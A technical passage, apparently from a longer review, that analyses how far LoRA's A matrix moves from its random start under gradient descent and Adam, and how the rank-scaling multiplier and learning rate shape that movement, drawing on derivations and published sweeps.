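They also argue, with a theorem and experiments, that a random A that stays frozen can be nearly as good as a trained one. This argument addresses whether A needs to move, which is a separate question from whether it does move, the subject of the similarity experiment.

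### A flat norm is compatible with a large displacement

Wu and colleagues plotted the norms of A and B during 1,000 steps of training on HellaSwag, a set of multiple-choice questions about how a passage continues. They used AdamW and put adapters on the query and value projections. B's norm rose quickly from zero, while A's norm stayed steady at a larger value and never fell below where it began. Wu and colleagues conclude that the updates to A are small and that the influence of its initial value, A0, persists throughout training.

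The curves don't establish either point, because the norm of A is not its distance from A0. The two are related by

‖A‖² = ‖A0‖² + ‖A − A0‖² + 2⟨A0, A − A0⟩

where the last term is twice the sum of the products of matching entries. If A moves at right angles to A0, which is typical of a movement unrelated to A0 in a space with thousands of dimensions, that term is zero and the norm grows very slowly:

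| Relative displacement | Increase in the norm of A |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% |
| 0.3 | 4.4% |
| 0.5 | 11.8% |
| 1 | 41.4% |

A can move without its norm changing. Swapping the rows of A preserves the norm exactly, and so does reversing the sign of every entry, which produces a relative displacement of 2, the largest possible when the norm is unchanged. A change in the norm does set a lower limit on the displacement, because the norm can't change by more than the distance A moves.

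A's norm curve also looks flatter than B's partly because the two matrices start at different norms. At rank 8 with PEFT's default initialization, ‖A0‖ is about 1.63, while B starts at zero. Suppose both matrices move a distance of 0.5, with A moving at right angles to A0. B's norm rises from 0 to 0.5, while A's rises from 1.63 to 1.71. On a shared plot, B appears to account for nearly all the movement, although both matrices have moved the same distance and A's relative displacement is 0.31.

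At the settings Wu and colleagues report, weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, would shrink A by less than one percent over the 1,000 steps, so it can't be masking much of A's movement in this run. The size of A0 is less certain, because their set-up gives the range of its entries as ±1/n, while their analysis gives the variance as 1/n. For this model, the two starting sizes differ by a factor of about 50. The steady curve fits the larger start better, because with the smaller one, a single full step at the lowest learning rate in their search would change an entry by about 8 percent of its typical size.

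Stable-LoRA's remedy is to shrink A, which displaces it without turning its row space. The method multiplies A by a factor slightly below 1 at each early step, until A's norm is comparable to B's after allowing for their widths. With a shrinkage of 0.001 per step, 500 steps leave 61 percent of A0, so the shrinking alone produces a relative displacement of 0.39.

### How much of the output passes through A0

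Liao and Yu measured the effect on the output, using the exact split into s·BA0x and s·B(A − A0)x. They write the energy of the output as a sum of three terms: the energy of the part through A0, the energy of the part through A's updates, and a cross term. The cross term is positive if the two parts reinforce each other and negative if they partly cancel. They trained Llama 3.2-1B and Llama 3-8B for three epochs on mathematics examples, with three seeds each. These are the average shares of the output energy at the end of training:

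| Model and start | Through A0 | Through A's updates | Cross term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-1B, standard start | 117.2% | 4.9% | −22.1% |
| Llama 3-8B, standard start | 117.4% | 8.1% | −25.5% |
| Llama 3.2-1B, smaller A0 | 3.1% | 85.9% | +11.1% |
| Llama 3-8B, smaller A0 | 1.5% | 90.4% | +8.1% |

With the standard initialization, A's initial value, A0, dominates the change in A during training. This was true within the first 5 percent of an epoch, about 30 steps at the default batch size, and remained true until the end of training.

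A's updates change the output by a larger percentage than their share of its energy, because energy is squared size. A share of 4.9 percent corresponds to 22 percent of the output's typical size, and 8.1 percent to 28 percent. Replacing the trained A with A0 would therefore change the adapter's output by roughly a quarter. The negative cross term shows that, on balance, A's updates partly cancelled A0's contribution. Without the updates, the output energy would have been about 17 percent higher.

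Liao and Yu call the part through A0, BA0x, "noise" and the part through A's updates "signal". These names can mislead because everything in B comes from training, so the "noise" includes whatever B has learned to do with A0's random features. If A were frozen, the entire output would count as noise by this definition. Yet when Liao and Yu fine-tune RoBERTa with A frozen, B alone learns the tasks well at suitable learning rates.

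The result also depends on A's learning rate. B equals its learning rate times a sum of update directions, and A − A0 equals A's learning rate times another such sum. Both parts of the output contain B, so B's learning rate cancels from the comparison, as the multiplier does. A's learning rate appears only in the part through the updates. If the update directions stayed the same, a tenfold increase in A's learning rate would raise that part's energy a hundredfold relative to A0's part. On the 1B model, the energy of the update part would go from about 4 percent of that of A0's part to about four times it. This is only a rough estimate, because the directions would change in practice. Liao and Yu's paper is mainly about LoRA+, a method that gives B a much higher learning rate than A, and their default rate for A is 10⁻⁵, thirty times lower than Ban and Ji's. If the energy runs used that default,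 the dominance of A0 is partly a result of the low rate.

Longer training should also make the part through A's updates larger relative to the part through A0, because the part through A0 grows only with B, while the part through the updates grows with both matrices. If successive steps don't cancel, the part through A0 grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the part through the updates grows in proportion to the square of that number. Rank affects the comparison only if the two parts add up differently across the adapter's r channels, which Liao and Yu's theory allows but doesn't predict.

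The size of A0 matters just as much. A0's entries have variance 1/n in Liao and Yu's standard initialization at its default scale, three times their variance in PEFT's. With the same B and the same updates to A, PEFT's smaller initialization would triple the updates' energy relative to that of A0's part, to about 13 percent on the 1B model and 21 percent on the 8B model.

The smaller A0 in the table has a variance of 1/n², so its entries are typically 64 times smaller than the standard start's in a layer with 4,096 inputs, and the updates account for nearly all of the output. In a separate comparison on Llama 3-8B with five seeds and a multiplier of 1, the standard and smaller starts reached almost the same accuracy on arithmetic problems, 76.35 and 76.42 percent, though they diverged at larger multipliers. A model's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether its adapter works mainly through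 A0 or through what A has learned.

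## How the multiplier divides change between A and B under plain gradient descent

We have no measurements that compare multipliers, so we have to derive the effect of s on A's movement mathematically. The derivation is easiest for plain gradient descent, but most LoRA training uses Adam, whose normalised steps change several of the conclusions.

### The first two steps

Let G0 be the gradient of the full weight matrix at the start and G1 the gradient after one step. As before, the first step changes only B:

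B1 = −η·s·G0·A0ᵀ

A first changes at the second step, by −η·s·B1ᵀ·G1. Substituting for B1 gives

A2 − A0 = η²·s²·A0·G0ᵀ·G1

B's first change is proportional to s, and A's first change is proportional to s². One factor of s in A's change comes from A's own gradient and the other from B.

Each row of A changes in the same way at any rank, so rank affects A's relative displacement at this stage only through s. If alpha is fixed and the gradients are similar, raising the rank from 16 to 256 makes the displacement after two steps 256 times smaller under alpha/r and 16 times smaller under alpha/√r. With a constant multiplier, the displacement stays the same.

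The proof in *A Rank Stabilization Scaling Factor for Fine-Tuning with LoRA* extends these orders to any fixed number of steps. The part of the adapter's output that passes through A0 is therefore of order s², and the part that passes through A's updates is of order s⁴. For a small enough multiplier, A's movement contributes almost nothing to the output. But the constants in these orders grow with the number of steps, and an adapter with a small multiplier needs more steps to learn the same thing.

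### A quantity that stays constant

As the learning rate shrinks, gradient descent approaches gradient flow, in which A and B change continuously. Time t in the flow corresponds to the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Rushka and Klabjan (2026), in *Rank-Accuracy Trade-off for LoRA*, prove that LoRA approaches the same flow whether the optimiser updates A and B together or in turn, provided the loss is smooth and both matrices stay bounded. The equations are

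dA/dt = −s·Bᵀ·G

dB/dt = −s·G·Aᵀ

By the product rule, AAᵀ changes at the rate −s·(BᵀGAᵀ + AGᵀB). Working out the rate for BᵀB gives exactly the same expression. The difference between the two therefore never changes, and since B starts at zero,

AAᵀ − BᵀB = A0A0ᵀ

The multiplier affects both rates equally, so this conservation law holds for every s. It also holds for any loss and any sequence of training data, because the derivation is valid for any G. The proofs in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of LoRA* (Xu, Min and colleagues, 2025) rely on the same law.

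Adding up the diagonal entries gives a relation between the norms:

‖A‖² = ‖A0‖² + ‖B‖²

Under gradient flow, A's norm can't fall below its starting value and B's norm can't exceed A's, whatever the multiplier. Wu and colleagues' norm curves match this pattern, with A never dropping below its starting norm, although their runs used AdamW.

The relation also sets a lower limit on A's movement. If B's norm grows to half that of A0, A's norm rises by 11.8 percent, so A must have moved by at least 11.8 percent of A0's norm. The relation sets no upper limit, because B can grow and then shrink back to zero while the rows of A change direction.

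The law is exact only for vanishingly small steps, as Castin, Nadjahi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Balanced LoRA*. A finite step changes AAᵀ − BᵀB by an amount proportional to η²s². In the earlier example with single numbers a and b, two steps at a learning rate of 0.1 took a² − b² from 0.25 to 0.245. Twenty steps at 0.01 would leave it at 0.2495. If a step overshoots and the gradient changes sign, A's norm can fall slightly below its starting value. In the same example, a gradient that flipped sign after the first step would move a from 0.5 to 0.495.

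Other optimisers can deviate further from the law. Weight decay shrinks AAᵀ − BᵀB towards zero, as does sharpness-aware minimisation, which takes its gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher. *Implicit Regularization of Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Scale-Invariant Problems* (2024) tracks half the difference between the squared norms of A and B while fine-tuning RoBERTa-large with LoRA, and finds a clear trend towards equal norms under sharpness-aware minimisation.

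### One case solved exactly

The conservation law limits how A and B can move, but it doesn't determine how far they move. Solving a simple case completely helps find that distance. The results below are calculated rather than measured.

Suppose the loss asks for a single change to the layer: inputs along a direction v should produce more output along a direction u. Both directions have length 1, and the gradient is G = −g·u·vᵀ, with a constant strength g. Let a = Av, the r numbers with which A responds to v, and let b = Bᵀu, the r weights with which B writes to u. The flow equations reduce to

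da/dt = s·g·b

db/dt = s·g·a

Each grows at a rate set by the other. With b at zero and a at a0 = A0v to begin with, the solution is

a = a0·cosh θ and b = a0·sinh θ, where θ = s·g·t

Here cosh θ is the average of e^θ and e^−θ, and sinh θ is half their difference. For small θ, sinh θ is about θ and cosh θ is about 1 + θ²/2, so the change in B is again proportional to s and the change in A to s².

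A's response to any input at right angles to v stays as it was. In full, the two matrices are

A = A0·(I + (cosh θ − 1)·vvᵀ)

B = sinh θ·u·vᵀA0ᵀ

A's response to v has grown by a factor of cosh θ. The matrix as a whole has moved much less in relative terms, because v is only one of n input directions and a0 has only about 1/√n of the size of A0:

relative displacement of A ≈ (cosh θ − 1)/√n

For a layer with 4,096 inputs, √n is 64. A's response to v can double while A moves by only 1.6 percent.

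It remains to connect θ to what the adapter has learned. Let D be the achieved change, meaning how much output along u the adapter adds for one unit of input along v. D is s times the dot product of b and a, which is s·|a0|²·sinh θ·cosh θ. Each entry of A0 has variance σ² = 1/(3n) under PEFT's default start, so |a0|² averages r·σ², and

D ≈ s·r·σ²·sinh(2θ)/2

### Training to the same achieved change

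Take n = 4,096, alpha = 16 and a target of D = 0.1. Solving the last equation for θ gives these results, with training time in units of 1/g:

| Rule and rank | Multiplier s | Growth in A's response to v (cosh θ) | Relative displacement of A | Distance B moved ÷ distance A moved | Training time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| alpha/r, rank 16 | 1 | 8.8 | 12.2% | 1.12 | 2.9 |
| alpha/r, rank 256 | 0.0625 | 8.8 | 12.2% | 1.12 | 45.8 |
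| alpha/√r, rank 16 | 4 | 4.4 | 5.4% | 1.26 | 0.5 |
| alpha/√r, rank 256 | 1 | 2.3 | 2.0% | 1.59 | 1.5 |

Under alpha/r, A moves equally far at every rank, because the equation for D depends on the multiplier s and the rank r only through their product, which is always alpha. Under alpha/√r the product is alpha·√r, which grows with rank, so a high-rank adapter reaches the target with less growth in A and B. With a constant multiplier of 1, the product is r, and the displacement falls even faster with rank, from about 53 percent at rank 1 to 12.2 percent at rank 16 and 2.0 percent at rank 256.

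When cosh θ is well above 1, a simpler formula comes close:

relative displacement of A ≈ √(3·D/(s·r)) − 1/√n

The choice of D = 0.1 is arbitrary, and the displacement grows roughly as the square root of D. At rank 256 with D = 1, A would move by 42 percent under alpha/r and 9 percent under alpha/√r.

When A has moved by 12 percent, its response to v is 8.8 times its starting value. About 89 percent of the adapter's output for an input along v therefore passes through A's updates, and the rest through A0. For rsLoRA at rank 256, A moves by only 2 percent, but its updates still account for 57 percent of that output.

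At rank 16 under alpha/r, A moves almost as far as B in absolute terms (0.28 versus 0.32), although A's norm rises by less than one percent.

### Training for the same time

The comparison changes if every adapter trains for the same time. With g and t fixed, θ is proportional to s. It therefore falls as 1/r under alpha/r and as 1/√r under alpha/√r, and a constant multiplier keeps it the same at every rank. These are the results for g·t = 1, again with alpha at 16:

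| Rule and rank | θ | Relative displacement of A | Achieved change D |
|---|---|---|---|
| alpha/r, rank 16 | 1 | 0.85% | 0.0024 |
| alpha/r, rank 256 | 0.0625 | 0.003% | 0.00008 |
| alpha/√r, rank 16 | 4 | 41% | 3.9 |
| alpha/√r, rank 256 | 1 | 0.85% | 0.038 |
| s = 1, rank 16 | 1 | 0.85% | 0.0024 |
| s = 1, rank 256 | 1 | 0.85% | 0.038 |

Standard LoRA at rank 256 now has by far the smallest displacement, although it tied for the largest when all the adapters had to reach the same D. It has learned almost nothing, and to reach D = 0.1 it needs about 31 times as many steps as rsLoRA at the same rank, or a learning rate about 31 times as high.

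A larger multiplier therefore moves A more in a given time but less for a given change in the model. A change of variables explains both effects. Suppose one run has multiplier s, starting matrix A0 and learning rate η, and another has multiplier 1, starting matrix √s·A0 and learning rate s·η. Under plain gradient descent, the second run's matrices are √s times the first's at every step, so the two models are identical and A has the same relative displacement in both.

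Raising the multiplier therefore has the same effect as raising the learning rate and enlarging the random start together. The higher learning rate makes A move faster. The larger start means A and B need to grow by a smaller factor to produce the same D. Which effect matters depends on how the user trains. Raising the rank while keeping the old learning rate and number of steps compares adapters at equal time, while adjusting the learning rate until each adapter fits the data equally well comes closer to comparing them at equal achieved change.

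The rank-stabilisation theorem fixes the learning rate and number of steps, so it covers the equal-time case, in which θ goes to zero as the rank grows and A must stay near A0. The result that A hardly moves at high rank therefore doesn't apply to adapters trained long enough to make up for a small multiplier. For example, at rank 256 under alpha/r, an adapter trained to D = 0.1 has θ of about 2.9 and a growth factor of 8.8, compared with 5.1 from the leading-order estimate 1 + θ²/2.

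### Where the calculation stops applying

A gradient of constant strength is unrealistic, because the gradient normally shrinks as the model approaches a minimum of the loss. If the strength g varies but u and v stay fixed, only the timing changes, and the same solution holds with g·t replaced by the integral of g over time. The relation between D and the displacement of A is unchanged, so the equal-change table still holds but the equal-time table doesn't. In particular, the value of 3.9 for rsLoRA at rank 16 would rarely occur in practice, since the gradient would fade or reverse long before then.

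The fixed direction is a more serious restriction, because real fine-tuning involves many changes at once and the gradient changes direction during training. If reducing the loss requires k changes of equal size along orthogonal input directions, with k well below r, the displacement grows by a factor of about √k. Ten changes of 0.1 each would increase A's displacement under alpha/r from 12 percent to about 38 percent. A figure for a single direction is therefore more useful for comparing multipliers than for predicting how far A will move in a real run.

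The formulas also use the average value of |a0|². At rank 256 the actual value is typically within about 9 percent of this average, and at rank 16 within about 35 percent. At rank 1, |a0|² is the square of a single random number. If v is spread over many inputs, that number is roughly Gaussian, and its square is below 1.6 percent of the average in one run out of ten.

This makes the growth factor at rank 1 very unpredictable. With s = 16 and D = 0.1, cosh θ is about 70 when |a0|² is at its tenth percentile and 5.4 at its ninetieth. The displacement varies much less, at 13.5 and 11.2 percent, because a weak starting response grows by a larger factor but from a smaller base. A weak start mainly slows training, which takes about twice as long at the tenth percentile as at the ninetieth.

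### Published analyses of the same flow

Rushka and Klabjan solve the flow for a loss that does fade. They train the adapter to match a target matrix as closely as its rank allows, with half the squared error as the loss. They start A aligned with the target's singular vectors, the pairs of input and output directions along which a matrix acts independently, so each direction trains separately. They know of no closed-form solution for the usual random start.

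Their formula for the final growth of A in one of these directions agrees with the calculation above. The formula has no multiplier, so its target singular value corresponds to D/s, and the square of A's starting entry corresponds to r·σ². With those substitutions, it gives 8.8 for alpha/r and 2.3 for alpha/√r at rank 256. The agreement confirms that the final displacement doesn't depend on the gradient staying constant.

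They also solve a case with a random start, in which the loss depends only on the trace of the weight matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries. The gradient is then a multiple of the identity matrix, so it is equally large in every input direction. A stays an exact multiple of A0 throughout training, so its row space doesn't change, even though its relative displacement is cosh θ − 1, without the division by √n.

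Xu and colleagues study very small random starts, on a problem with two layers of pretrained weights and a target that differs from the pretrained one by a single direction. The adapter first turns towards that direction, in an alignment phase, and then the loss falls steadily. A smaller start lengthens the alignment phase only logarithmically and leads to a lower final loss. Their simplified solution combines a growing and a shrinking exponential, which together give the cosh and sinh above. As printed, the solution leaves out the part of A at right angles to v, which doesn't move and, with an ordinary start, makes up nearly all of A.

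Including it shows why a smaller start helps. B is built from A0's random responses, so the adapter also reacts to inputs that have nothing to do with v. Since s·BA has a single output direction, the natural check is the cosine between the input direction it reacts to and v:

cosine ≈ cosh θ/√(cosh²θ + n/r)

At D = 0.1 and rank 16 under alpha/r, the cosine is only 0.48. Making A0 ten times smaller raises the cosine to 0.98 and the relative displacement of A from 12 to 135 percent. This fits Liao and Yu's finding that with a much smaller A0, A's updates produce nearly all of the output.

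The multiplier has a similar effect. At rank 256 the cosine is 0.91 under alpha/r and 0.50 under alpha/√r, so the alpha/r adapter, which moves A further, also makes a cleaner change. Real training would correct some of the unwanted responses that raised the loss, which a gradient with a fixed direction can't do.

Xu and colleagues support their theory with simulations of the two-layer problem at rank 4, where smaller initializations gave better alignment and lower loss. They also trained an adapter on the last layer of ResNet-50, an image classifier, with initialization standard deviations between 1.0 and 0.025. Smaller initializations again gave lower training and validation losses. Because that experiment used Adam, at a learning rate of 0.01, it is better evidence that a small initialization helps than that the gradient-flow theory explains why.

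Castin and colleagues treat the remaining difference between A and B as a defect to remove. They call an adapter balanced when AAᵀ equals BᵀB, and prove for a single linear layer that, among all pairs of matrices with the same product, balanced pairs allow the fastest final convergence. Under gradient flow, an adapter with LoRA's usual initialisation never becomes exactly balanced, because AAᵀ − BᵀB stays at A0A0ᵀ. Their method, BaLoRA, rebalances the two matrices after every optimiser step without changing the product BA. Some of A's displacement in a BaLoRA adapter therefore comes from the rebalancing and would occur even if the model had learned nothing at that step.

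## The multiplier under Adam and a tuned learning rate

Adam normalises its steps, which removes most of the multiplier's direct effect on how far A moves in a given number of steps. The multiplier still affects A, mainly by changing which learning rate works best.

### How far A moves at a given learning rate

Suppose every step changes each entry of A by the learning rate η. After t steps, no entry has moved by more than η·t. A has r·n entries, so its distance from A0 is at most η·t·√(rn). With PEFT's default initialization, ‖A0‖ is about √(r/3), which gives

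relative displacement of A ≤ about η·t·√(3n)

The rank cancels because a larger A has more entries to move but also a larger starting norm. The multiplier doesn't appear at all.

A reaches this limit only if each entry moves in the same direction at every step. If the directions are random, an entry typically ends up η·√t from where it began, and the displacement is about η·√t·√(3n). With a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, 1,000 steps and 4,096 inputs, the displacement is about 11 if each entry's steps all have the same sign, and A0 then accounts for less than one percent of A's squared norm. If the signs are random, the displacement is about 0.35, so A is still mostly A0 and its norm has grown by only about 6 percent. If the learning rate decays linearly to zero, the two displacements drop to about 5.5 and 0.20.

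Adam's steps can be shorter or longer than one learning rate. When a gradient is pure noise, Adam's running average shrinks the typical step to about 0.23 learning rates, but neighbouring steps tend to point the same way, so the total displacement is still about 0.35. An entry whose gradient suddenly grows can move by more than one learning rate. Liao and Yu prove a limit on Adam's step for any sequence of gradients and any width, but at the usual settings this limit is about 73 learning rates, far above a typical step.

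The multiplier can still affect A indirectly. With a larger s, the same movement of A and B changes the model more, so the loss may level off and the gradients may start changing sign sooner. A would then end up closer to A0, the opposite of what happens under gradient descent. A very small s can also shrink A's gradients until they are comparable to the constant, usually 10⁻⁸, that Adam adds to its denominator. Adam's steps then become shorter than they would otherwise be at the same learning rate.

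### How the best learning rate depends on rank

Chen and colleagues start from the change that one training step makes to the adapter's output. If A and B are the matrices before the step, and ΔA and ΔB are the changes to them, the output on an input x changes by

s·B·ΔA·x + s·ΔB·A·x + s·ΔB·ΔA·x

The change in the adapter's output is the sum of three contributions, which come from A's change, B's change, and the two changes together. Chen and colleagues look for learning rates at which this total neither vanishes nor explodes as the width n and the rank r grow, with the number of steps held fixed. They assume a single trainable adapter, updated by the sign rule, and a loss on one example.

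The contribution of B's change, s·ΔB·A·x, is the easiest to estimate. Every entry of ΔB is η or −η, and within each row the signs follow those of Ax, so the r products add up instead of cancelling. The result is about η·s·r times the typical size of an entry of Ax. That size is of order one at the start. Whenever A moves, each of its rows moves along the signs of x, which changes each entry of Ax by η times the sum of the absolute values in x, or roughly η·n. Theorem 4.3 of the paper therefore gives the change in output at each step as the larger of

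η·s·r and η²·s·r·n

η·s·r measures the effect of changing B with A at its initial value A0, and η²·s·r·n includes the learned change in A. Keeping η²·s·r·n constant makes the best learning rate proportional to 1/√(n·s·r). η·s·r then also stays bounded, provided the rank r doesn't exceed the width n.

| Multiplier | Predicted best learning rate | Implied relative displacement of A at rank 256, compared with rank 16 |
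|---|---|---|
| s = 1 | Proportional to r^(−1/2) | A quarter |
| s = 1/√r | Proportional to r^(−1/4) | A half |
| s = 1/r | The same at every rank | Unchanged |

The displacements in the last column are inferred by putting the predicted learning rates into the formula η·t·√(3n), and are not a result from the paper. They assume that every rank trains for the same number of steps and that the steps are equally consistent in direction. Width cancels because the best learning rate falls as 1/√n while the formula contains √n, so the theory does not predict that A stays closer to A0 in a wider model.

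In the gradient-flow calculation for adapters trained to the same achieved change, the leading term, √(3·D/(s·r)), also falls as 1/√(s·r). In both calculations, A and B have to produce a fixed change in the model, and that change is proportional to s·r times the square of their movement.

### What the sweeps found

Chen and colleagues tested these predictions with AdamW on two language models (Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-3B), the text classifier RoBERTa-large, the image classifier ViT-Huge and the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-2B. They varied the rank from 4 to 1,024 and the learning rate by factors of two, and used one random seed.

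With s at 1, the best learning rate fell as the rank rose, by about half for each fourfold increase in rank on most models. Qwen2.5-3B was a partial exception, with the same best rate at ranks 16 and 64. On Llama-3.2-1B, the best rate fell similarly with multipliers of 2 and 4. With s at 1/r, the best rates for different ranks were typically within a factor of two of each other. These rates were much higher than with s at 1, and training could diverge at rates only slightly above the best one.

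The same patterns appeared in reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 500 GSM8K problems with GRPO, which samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score better than the others. The reward was mostly for a correct final answer, with a small bonus for the right format. As rank rose from 1 to 256, the best learning rate fell when s was 1 and hardly changed when s was 1/r. The best reward was similar at every rank when s was 1.

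They also reversed the usual initialization, making B random and setting A to zero. With s = 1, their theory then predicts that the best learning rate is proportional to 1/n at every rank, the same scaling it predicts for full fine-tuning. The sweeps matched the theory for most models. In the GRPO experiment, the best rate was 2⁻¹⁸, or about 4 × 10⁻⁶, both for full fine-tuning and for the reversed initialization at rank 256. At four times that rate, the reward collapsed to near zero in both.

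The sweeps didn't include s = 1/√r, so the prediction for rsLoRA is untested. It would also be hard to confirm on this grid, because the best rate should change by only a factor of two, or one grid step, between ranks 16 and 256. Chen and colleagues didn't measure how far A moved in any of these runs.

### Does A act as if it were fixed?

Chen and colleagues conclude that with LoRA's usual initialization, A behaves more like a fixed random projection as the rank grows, and most of the learning happens in B. Their reason is that at the best learning rate, the contribution of B's change, s·ΔB·A·x, stays constant in size, while the two contributions that contain ΔA shrink as 1/√r.

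A can still move far from A0. The A in s·ΔB·A·x is the current matrix, including everything it has learned. In the paper's table of results, the entries of Ax grow as √n at the best learning rate, while the entries of A0x are of order one. The proof in the appendix confirms that the growth comes from A's accumulated updates. With 4,096 inputs, s at 1 and constants ignored, the learned part of Ax is 16 times as large as A0x at rank 16 and 4 times as large at rank 256. With s at 1/r, it is 64 times as large at both ranks.

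The factor of 1/√r is also doubtful, because it relies on independence assumptions. To estimate s·B·ΔA·x, the appendix treats B as a random matrix unrelated to the error signal. For s·ΔB·ΔA·x, it assumes that the signs of A's output are independent of the signs of the error signal after it has passed back through B. But B is made of past error signals. In the paper's single-example setting, suppose the signs of the error stay the same throughout training. After t − 1 steps, B is then

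B = −(t − 1)·η·sign(d)·sign(A0x)ᵀ

where d is the error signal at the layer's output. From the second step onwards, A moves by η·sign(A0x)·sign(x)ᵀ at every step. Multiplying the two gives r terms that all have the same sign, so A's change contributes about (t − 1)·η²·s·r·n, with no loss of a factor of √r. Once A has learned more than it started with, A's change and B's change contribute about equally to each step.

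The corresponding claim about the reversed initialization is much safer. With that initialization, B starts with entries of about 1/√r and moves by about 1/n per step, so it stays close to its initial value over a fixed number of steps.

The learning-rate sweeps can be used to test whether A's movement matters. If A were effectively fixed, the output would change in proportion to s·η, and dividing s by r would raise the best learning rate by a factor of r. If A's learned part matters, the output changes in proportion to s·η², and the best learning rate rises only by a factor of √r. Between ranks 4 and 1,024, the ratio of the best rate at s = 1/r to the best rate at s = 1 should therefore grow 256-fold if A is fixed and 16-fold if it moves. In the sweeps, the best rate at s = 1 halves with every fourfold increase in rank, while the best rate at s = 1/r stays within a factor of two, so the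 ratio grows by a factor of between 8 and 32. This is indirect evidence that A moves.

However, A moves much less consistently than the single-example theory predicts. Liao and Yu found that A0 accounts for most of the adapter's output on Llama 3.2-1B. If that run used their default learning rate for A, 10⁻⁵, it took about 1,875 steps at that rate. If every step had moved A in the same direction, A's updates would have produced an output about 30 times as large as A0's part in a layer with 2,048 inputs. Based on the measured energies, their output was only about a fifth as large as A0's part.

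Liao and Yu also measured how well A's updates line up with the inputs. They trained four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on batches of mathematics examples. At each size they computed the product of one row of A's update with an input, then estimated how this product grows with the width n. The single-example theory predicts growth in proportion to n. In the query projections, the product grew only as about n^0.3 at the fifth step. The cosine between update and input fell roughly as 1/√n, as it would for two unrelated directions. In the last block's down-projection (a feed-forward matrix in the model itself, not LoRA's A), the product grew as about n^1.6 and the cosine changed little with width. A's movement may therefore matter much more in some layers of a model than in others.

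### Why the two optimisers give different exponents

Kalajdzievski's theorem says that s should fall as 1/√r, but in Chen and colleagues' theory the rule that leaves the best learning rate unchanged is 1/r. Both depend on the same sum over the r channels of the adapter. The difference is in how many times the multiplier enters:

| Optimiser | Change in output per step | Multiplier that cancels the rank |
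|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, first step | η·s²·r | 1/√r |
| Sign rule, A still at A0 | η·s·r | 1/r |
| Sign rule, A's learned part dominant | η²·s·r·n | 1/r |

Under gradient descent, there are two factors of s, one of which comes from the size of B's gradient, so s only has to fall as 1/√r for s² to cancel r. The sign rule discards the gradient's size, which leaves one factor of s, so s has to fall as 1/r. Whether A moves doesn't change this 1/r scaling, but it does change the best learning rate at a given rank.

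Neither rule is exact in practice, because the r channels don't always add up perfectly. Liao and Yu tested this by measuring how the effect of one B update on an input grows with rank, after allowing for the size of A's output. An exponent of 1 means that all the channels agree, and an exponent of 0.5 means that they add up like random numbers. With the standard initialization, the exponents (taking medians over outputs) were:

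| Model | First update | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.99 | 0.92 |

If the exponent is p, the multiplier that cancels the rank under the sign rule is r^(−p). On these figures, 1/r suits RoBERTa, while 1/√r is closer for Llama even under Adam. The two rules can therefore lead to the same multiplier for different reasons. An exponent below 1 would also explain why, in Chen and colleagues' sweeps with s at 1/r, the smallest ranks tended to do best at slightly lower learning rates than the larger ones. They attribute this to the theory being less accurate at small ranks.

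These exponents describe single updates, not the accumulated movement of A and B, so we can't use them to determine which rule is best over a whole run. If A's learned part dominates, the sweep at s = 1 also fits an exponent near 1 better than one near 0.5, even on Llama.

### Are alpha and the learning rate interchangeable?

Hu and colleagues treated the multiplier and the learning rate as roughly interchangeable under Adam, provided the starting values were also rescaled. The change of variables used earlier for gradient descent makes this precise. Under Adam, a run with multiplier s and learning rate η is equivalent to a run with multiplier 1, starting matrix √s·A0 and learning rate √s·η. The matching learning rate for gradient descent was s·η, but under Adam s no longer affects the size of the steps in A and B. The match is exact apart from weight decay and the small constant in Adam's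 denominator.

So quadrupling alpha has the same effect as doubling both the learning rate and A0, the random initial value of A. Alpha and the learning rate are interchangeable only if the size of A0 doesn't matter, which is the point in dispute.

*The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* argues that the multiplier s and the learning rate η are not interchangeable. The paper splits each update into a "signal", s·(B·ΔA + ΔB·A), and a "drift", s·ΔB·ΔA. Under Adam, with A and B held at their current values, the signal is proportional to s·η and the drift to s·η². Raising the learning rate therefore increases the drift relative to the signal, while raising alpha increases both by the same factor. The signal helps lower the loss, but the drift has no guaranteed direction.

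The argument is strongest while A is close to A0. Once the learned part of A dominates its output, A and B are both proportional to the learning rate, so the signal also grows as s·η² and a higher learning rate no longer worsens the ratio.

The paper illustrates the difference with a small five-layer network trained for 100 steps. Multiplying the learning rate by 128 made training diverge, while multiplying alpha by 256 did not. But by the change of variables, multiplying alpha by 256 is equivalent to multiplying both the learning rate and the initial values by only 16. The two runs therefore didn't increase the step size by the same factor.

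The sweeps on language models are better evidence. They covered two sizes of Llama 3 and two datasets. With the learning rate fixed at 1 or 2 × 10⁻⁵, values typical of full fine-tuning, the best alpha was about C·√r. On Tulu 3, a general instruction dataset, C was 256 for the smaller model and 512 for the larger one. On OpenThoughts, a reasoning dataset, it was 1,024 for both. The lowest loss on Tulu 3 kept falling as alpha increased, even when the learning rate was retuned for each alpha. On the larger model, training and evaluation loss curves at large alpha also came close to those of full fine-tuning.

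At rank 16, with C at 256, the recommended setting gives a multiplier of 64. After the change of variables, using this multiplier with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ is equivalent to using a multiplier of 1, a learning rate of 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ and a random A0 eight times larger. The paper reports that when alpha is small, ordinary LoRA needs about ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴. The two recipes therefore use almost the same effective learning rate and differ mainly in the size of A0.

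Liao and Yu happen to have tested a start eight times larger. They compared it with their standard start on mathematics problems, using the same learning rate for A and B. Assuming their default multiplier of 1, each run with the larger start is equivalent to a run with the standard start, a multiplier of 64 and an eighth of the learning rate:

| Learning rate | Accuracy, standard A0 | Accuracy, A0 eight times larger | Equivalent learning rate at s = 64 |
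|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 34.74% | 39.56% | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 48.26% | 56.08% | 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 57.83% | 60.27% | 3.75 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻³ | 62.15% | 60.15% | 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 × 10⁻³ | 60.72% | 57.10% | 3.75 × 10⁻⁴ |

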